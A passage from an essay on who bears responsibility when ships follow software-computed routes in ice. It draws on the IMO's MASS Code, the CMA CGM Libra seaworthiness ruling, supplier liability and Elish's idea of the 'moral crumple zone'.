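The IMO's MASS Code requires a human master to be responsible for the ship in every mode of operation, with the means to intervene when necessary. The master may work from a remote operations centre ashore if nobody is on board, but should otherwise be on the ship. On a crewed cargo ship in ice, the master would therefore be on board and answerable for safety even if people ashore were steering.

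The Code allows several masters to be responsible for one ship during a voyage, but only one at a time. This could be awkward in ice if one master, working ashore, approves the lead out of Kemi and goes off duty, and a second takes over when the uncrewed ship is 20 miles into it. The second master would then be responsible for a ship in a position somebody else chose. The Code calls for the new master to have enough time and information before a handover to understand the situation, but a closing lead may not leave enough time. If the ship then stopped, an investigator would need to know who approved the route as well as who was in command.

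Because the Code is voluntary, a flag state can try it without adopting all of it. According to IMO (2026), the organization's Maritime Safety Committee is due to meet in December 2026 and re-establish a working group to plan a period for collecting experience with the voluntary Code. The IMO expects to use the results to develop a mandatory Code in 2028, which is planned to enter into force in 2032.

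The IMO stressed in its announcement that the master keeps overall responsibility at all times, even when not on board, so it apparently isn't treating that responsibility as experimental. However, the provisions concern the safe operation of the ship and don't determine who pays for a lost cargo.

### A safe route with a missing warning

The *CMA CGM Libra* case shows that a shipowner may bear the loss when the master makes a planning mistake. The container ship ran aground on 18 May 2011 while leaving Xiamen, China, for Hong Kong. Lord Hamblen (2021) gave the UK Supreme Court's unanimous judgment in *Alize 1954 and another v Allianz Elementar Versicherungs AG and others*.

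The ship carried a notice warning that many depths around Xiamen were less than charted. It also gave a minimum depth of 14 metres in the buoyed fairway, which was enough for the ship. The trial judge found that the obvious conclusion for a prudent navigator was to stay between the buoys. But the crew had not marked the warning on the chart or mentioned it in the passage plan (the court's term for the voyage plan). On the way out, the master left the fairway to pass west of a buoy, and the ship hit a shoal.

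The planned track was safe and stayed in the fairway, but the master left the fairway. The plan was defective because it omitted the reason the water beside the track was dangerous. The trial judge found that this omission probably contributed to the master's decision, since a warning on the chart would probably have stopped him. He also found the decision negligent.

This case is evidence against always letting captains leave a planned route. One expert at the trial said that a proper plan prevents bad spur-of-the-moment decisions. The crew of the *Libra* had a good route on the chart, but the master overrode it without the information that would have shown him the danger.

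The refloating cost about $9.5 million. The shipowners claimed about $13 million from the cargo owners in general average, a rule by which everyone with property on a ship shares the cost of saving it. Most of the cargo owners paid, but about 8% refused, and the shipowners sued them for roughly $800,000.

An owner can't recover these contributions if the owner's breach of the contract of carriage caused the loss. The contracts incorporated the Hague Rules, a 1924 convention on the carriage of goods by sea. Under these rules, the carrier must exercise due diligence to make the ship seaworthy before and at the beginning of the voyage. But the carrier isn't responsible for loss caused by the master's neglect "in the navigation or in the management of the ship". The owners argued that a bad passage plan was a navigational mistake of this kind.

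Lord Hamblen accepted that planning a passage is a matter of navigation, but the navigation exception doesn't protect a carrier whose crew has made the ship unseaworthy before it sails. The courts applied the prudent owner test, under which a ship is unseaworthy if a careful owner who knew about the defect would have required it to be fixed before departure. The trial judge thought it inconceivable that such an owner would have let the *Libra* leave with the passage plan it had.

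The shipowners also argued that they had done everything an owner could. They had employed a competent master, and the ship carried the chart and the notice. The cargo owners' expert did not criticize the shipowners' safety management system. The shipowners still lost, because the duty to exercise due diligence is non-delegable. An owner can give the work to the crew but remains responsible if the crew does it carelessly.

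The Supreme Court therefore rejected the owners' claim for $800,000. No one in the case sought damages from the owners, so the court awarded none, but a cargo owner whose goods were ruined could rely on the same kind of breach to claim them.

Under the ruling, a plan can be questionable without being defective. In the *Torepo*, an earlier grounding case, Mr Justice David Steel said that passage planning "is not a science" and inevitably involves judgement. Two captains could disagree about whether to pass east or west of an ice field and both have good plans.

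### When software draws up the plan

It is unclear whether any court has yet applied the *Libra* ruling to a route computed by software. The argument carries over fairly easily, though. Suppose a planner computes the route from Kemi and leaves out a notice that ice has carried away two buoys near a shoal. The captain approves the route, moves half a mile off the track to avoid a ridge, and runs aground on the shoal. A court hearing a cargo claim under the Hague Rules would probably work through these questions:

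1. Was the plan defective when the ship sailed?
2. Would a prudent owner who knew of the defect have had it corrected first?
3. Did the defect help to cause the grounding?
4. Can the owner prove due diligence in making the ship seaworthy?

The first question is a problem for planners that produce only waypoints. The software may have excluded a shoal from its grid because the water was too shallow, while the officer saw only a line on an ordinary chart. Similarly, on the *Libra*, the warning was on board but not on the document the officer would look at. A planner could reduce the risk by marking excluded areas near the route and giving the reason for each. A company could have its officers do this by hand, which would take longer but would also make them look at the water beside the track.

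The third question depends on what the captain would have done with a better plan, which the judge in the *Libra* had to infer. With a planner on board, investigators could see which version of the plan the captain opened and whether the missing notice was available elsewhere on the bridge. They would still have to judge whether the notice would have changed the captain's mind.

An owner who uses software for part of the work that makes a ship ready to sail should probably be no less responsible for it than for an officer doing the same work. Buying a respected planner and keeping it updated may not be a sufficient defence, since the *Libra* owners could say something similar about their crew and equipment and still lost.

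The seaworthiness duty under the Hague Rules applies before and at the beginning of the voyage, so a defect in the plan at departure from Kemi could make the ship unseaworthy. If the planner sends a bad revision two days later and the captain carelessly accepts it, the shipowner might be able to rely on the exception for navigational neglect. The same software error could therefore leave the loss with the shipowner if it was in the original plan, but with the cargo owners if it came in the revision.

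The exception to the owner's liability may not cover a mistake by routing software, because it lists the acts of the "master, mariner, pilot, or the servants of the carrier", and software is none of these. The owner can still rely on the captain's neglect if the captain should have noticed the mistake, but may need another exception if nobody on board could have noticed it.

Ice makes the first of these questions harder too, because the crew can't know at departure what the ice will be like on the third day. Lord Hamblen discussed a similar problem with an open porthole. A ship that sails with the porthole open may still be seaworthy if the crew can reach it and would be expected to close it before any water comes in. By the same reasoning, an old ice chart for the far end of the route might not be a defect if the plan requires the officers to get a new one in time. If the plan presents the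 old chart as current and includes no instruction to check it, the owner's position is much worse.

Lord Hamblen noted that the standard of seaworthiness, which is judged by what a prudent owner would do, may rise as ships, equipment and navigation improve. If good ice planners become common, a court might one day expect an owner to have one, and a captain who ignored its warning would need a better explanation than a captain would today. As far as the evidence shows, none of the planners described earlier is close to being standard equipment on merchant ships.

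The ruling gives owners a reason to check their captains' plans more closely. After the Court of Appeal decided the case in 2020, the owners' law firm advised in Mondaq's *Passage Planning And Unseaworthiness The Court Of Appeal Decision CMA CGM LIBRA* that owners would need to consider how to review passage plans before departure. With software, an office can check every ship's route in a few minutes. Such a review could catch a missing notice, but it could also turn into approval by the office, and a captain whose route differs from the planner's might then have to defend it before every voyage.

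### Where the supplier stands

A company that sells a route planner usually has no contract with the cargo owners or the crew, so when something goes wrong, the first claim is likely to be against the carrier. Similarly, in the *Hill Harmony* case, a routing firm recommended the northern route, but the dispute was between Whistler and Kawasaki, two companies in the chain of charters. Nobody had a reason to blame the firm, though, because its recommendation was good.

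An older English case suggests that owners can't easily pass their duty to a supplier. In the *Muncaster Castle* (1961), a ship repairer's employee didn't properly tighten some valve covers, and seawater damaged the cargo. The House of Lords held the carrier responsible even though the carrier had chosen a reputable repairer. A company that prepares a route for a particular voyage seems comparable to the repairer because it also helps get the ship ready.

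An owner may not be liable for a hidden error in software bought years ago. The Hague Rules exempt the carrier from loss caused by "latent defects not discoverable by due diligence", and English courts have generally not held carriers responsible for a builder's carelessness before the ship came under their control. The owner could argue that a coding error is a latent defect. The cargo owners could answer that the owner could have discovered it by testing the planner on old voyages or by comparing its routes with a captain's. The outcome may depend on how the error affected the route, because an absurd route would be easier to notice than one slightly too close to a shoal.

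After paying, the owner could try to recover the money from the supplier under the contract between them. Software contracts commonly limit the supplier's liability, sometimes to the price of the subscription, which would be far less than the $9.5 million spent on refloating the *Libra*. A large shipping company could negotiate better terms, but a small one might have to accept whatever the supplier offers. A research institute that gives its code away is unlikely to agree to cover such losses.

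The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and will cover products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured crew member might then be able to claim against the maker of a defective planner without proving negligence. The shipowner could not use the directive to claim for damage to the ship, because the directive excludes property used only for professional purposes. It also excludes open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which might include the free versions of PolarRoute and ICEPATHFINDER.

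Under the IMO's MASS Code, those who develop, deploy or operate software should have mechanisms for accountability, including audits and checks on the software's performance. On ships under the Code, these should help investigators find out who made the route planner and who changed its settings. The provision doesn't require the supplier to compensate anyone, so it would mainly provide evidence for a claim under another law.

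The planner's settings could be as important as its code. If the shipping company set the planner to minimise time under way and it did so correctly, the supplier could reasonably deny that the software was defective. A captain who didn't know about that setting would be in a poor position to correct it.

### Why keep the captain answerable

One reason the captain should still answer for the route, even if the owner pays and the supplier wrote the code, is that the captain is usually aboard. The captain can see that a lead is closing while the office is looking at yesterday's image, and is also in danger if the decision is wrong. This reason is much weaker when the captain works ashore, as the MASS Code allows for a ship with no one aboard.

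The captain may also have local knowledge that is missing from the planner, as captains did in the Turku workshop and on the Canadian icebreaker. A captain on a first winter voyage in the Baltic has much less of it. Being answerable doesn't make up for that inexperience, though it might persuade a sensible captain to ask for an ice navigator.

Another reason to hold captains answerable is that they can slow down, turn back or call an icebreaker within minutes, while a supplier can at best correct the software for the next voyage. Having to explain a decision also gives captains a reason to check it. But too much fear of blame could make them refuse good routes, which is roughly what the charterers complained of in the *Hill Harmony*.

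Courts and inspectors also need somebody to question. A captain can explain why the ship entered the lead, what the watch officers reported and whether the office had been complaining about delays. A planner's log may give the sequence of events more accurately. The IMO's MASS Code requires logged data to be available on request to investigators, who could also rerun the planner with the same data. But the log will not record what worried the captain, or that a manager telephoned before departure.

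These reasons support holding captains answerable for decisions they could actually make. They give little reason to hold captains answerable for a hidden error in the ship performance model. It is fair to ask a captain whether the ship was making the predicted speed, but not why the software used the constants for the wrong hull.

### Blame without control

The main objection to this arrangement comes from the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish. In a 2019 paper, she used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed for a failure in an automated system they had little control over. The front of a car crumples to protect the people inside, and in Elish's comparison, the human operator takes the blame and so protects the technology's reputation. Her examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France flight 447.

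For example, a company might send the captain of a ship bound for icy waters a computed route an hour before departure. The ice data are a day old, but the screen doesn't show their age. The captain approves the route because there is no time to draw another, and the ship gets stuck. The company can then use the approval as proof that the captain made the decision, since the captain had full authority on paper and nobody prevented a refusal.

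The objection is particularly strong when people are bad at noticing the software's mistakes, as some students in the Norwegian simulator experiment seem to have been. If trained people regularly miss these mistakes, a rule that the captain must check everything will mostly determine who is blamed afterwards.

A captain's answerability should arguably depend on how much control the captain really has. The IMO's MASS Code pairs the master's responsibility with the means to intervene, and calls for enough time and information to use them. If the company didn't provide these, an investigator has grounds to look at the company first. The captain of an ordinary ship with an advisory planner has weaker protection, because the MASS Code probably doesn't apply and the captain would have to rely on general rules about voyage planning and the company's duties under the ISM Code.

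The *Libra* shows that the law can hold one person at fault and make another bear the loss. The court found the master negligent, but the owners lost the money even though nobody had shown anything wrong with their systems. In Elish's crumple zone, the damage stays with the person nearest the controls, whereas the seaworthiness rule moved much of it to the owners, who can buy insurance, change their procedures and choose another planner.

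Under shared liability, the shipowner could compensate the cargo owners and then recover part of the money from a supplier whose software was defective, or from a charterer who insisted on an unsafe route. The captain would still have to explain the decision to enter the lead. This seems fairer than holding the captain liable for everything, and it gives each company a reason to fix the part of the system it controls. It works only if the contracts allow these claims, and a supplier that has limited its liability to the price of a year's subscription would risk little money.

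Another risk is that everyone involved blames somebody else. The office may say that the captain approved the route, the captain may say that the planner recommended it, and the supplier may say that the ice service provided the data. Keeping one master responsible at any given time ensures that the ship has a decision-maker while the companies argue, but it need not determine how they share the costs.

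Even if an insurer reimburses the owner for a stranded ship, the captain can still have their certificate suspended or serve a criminal sentence. Elish's objection is therefore strongest in criminal and disciplinary cases, where the owner's payment can't replace a fair judgement of what the captain could have known. The captain would have evidence to show the inquiry if they had written in the log at 09:30 that the ice data were 26 hours old, and that the office had no newer image but still wanted the ship to sail.
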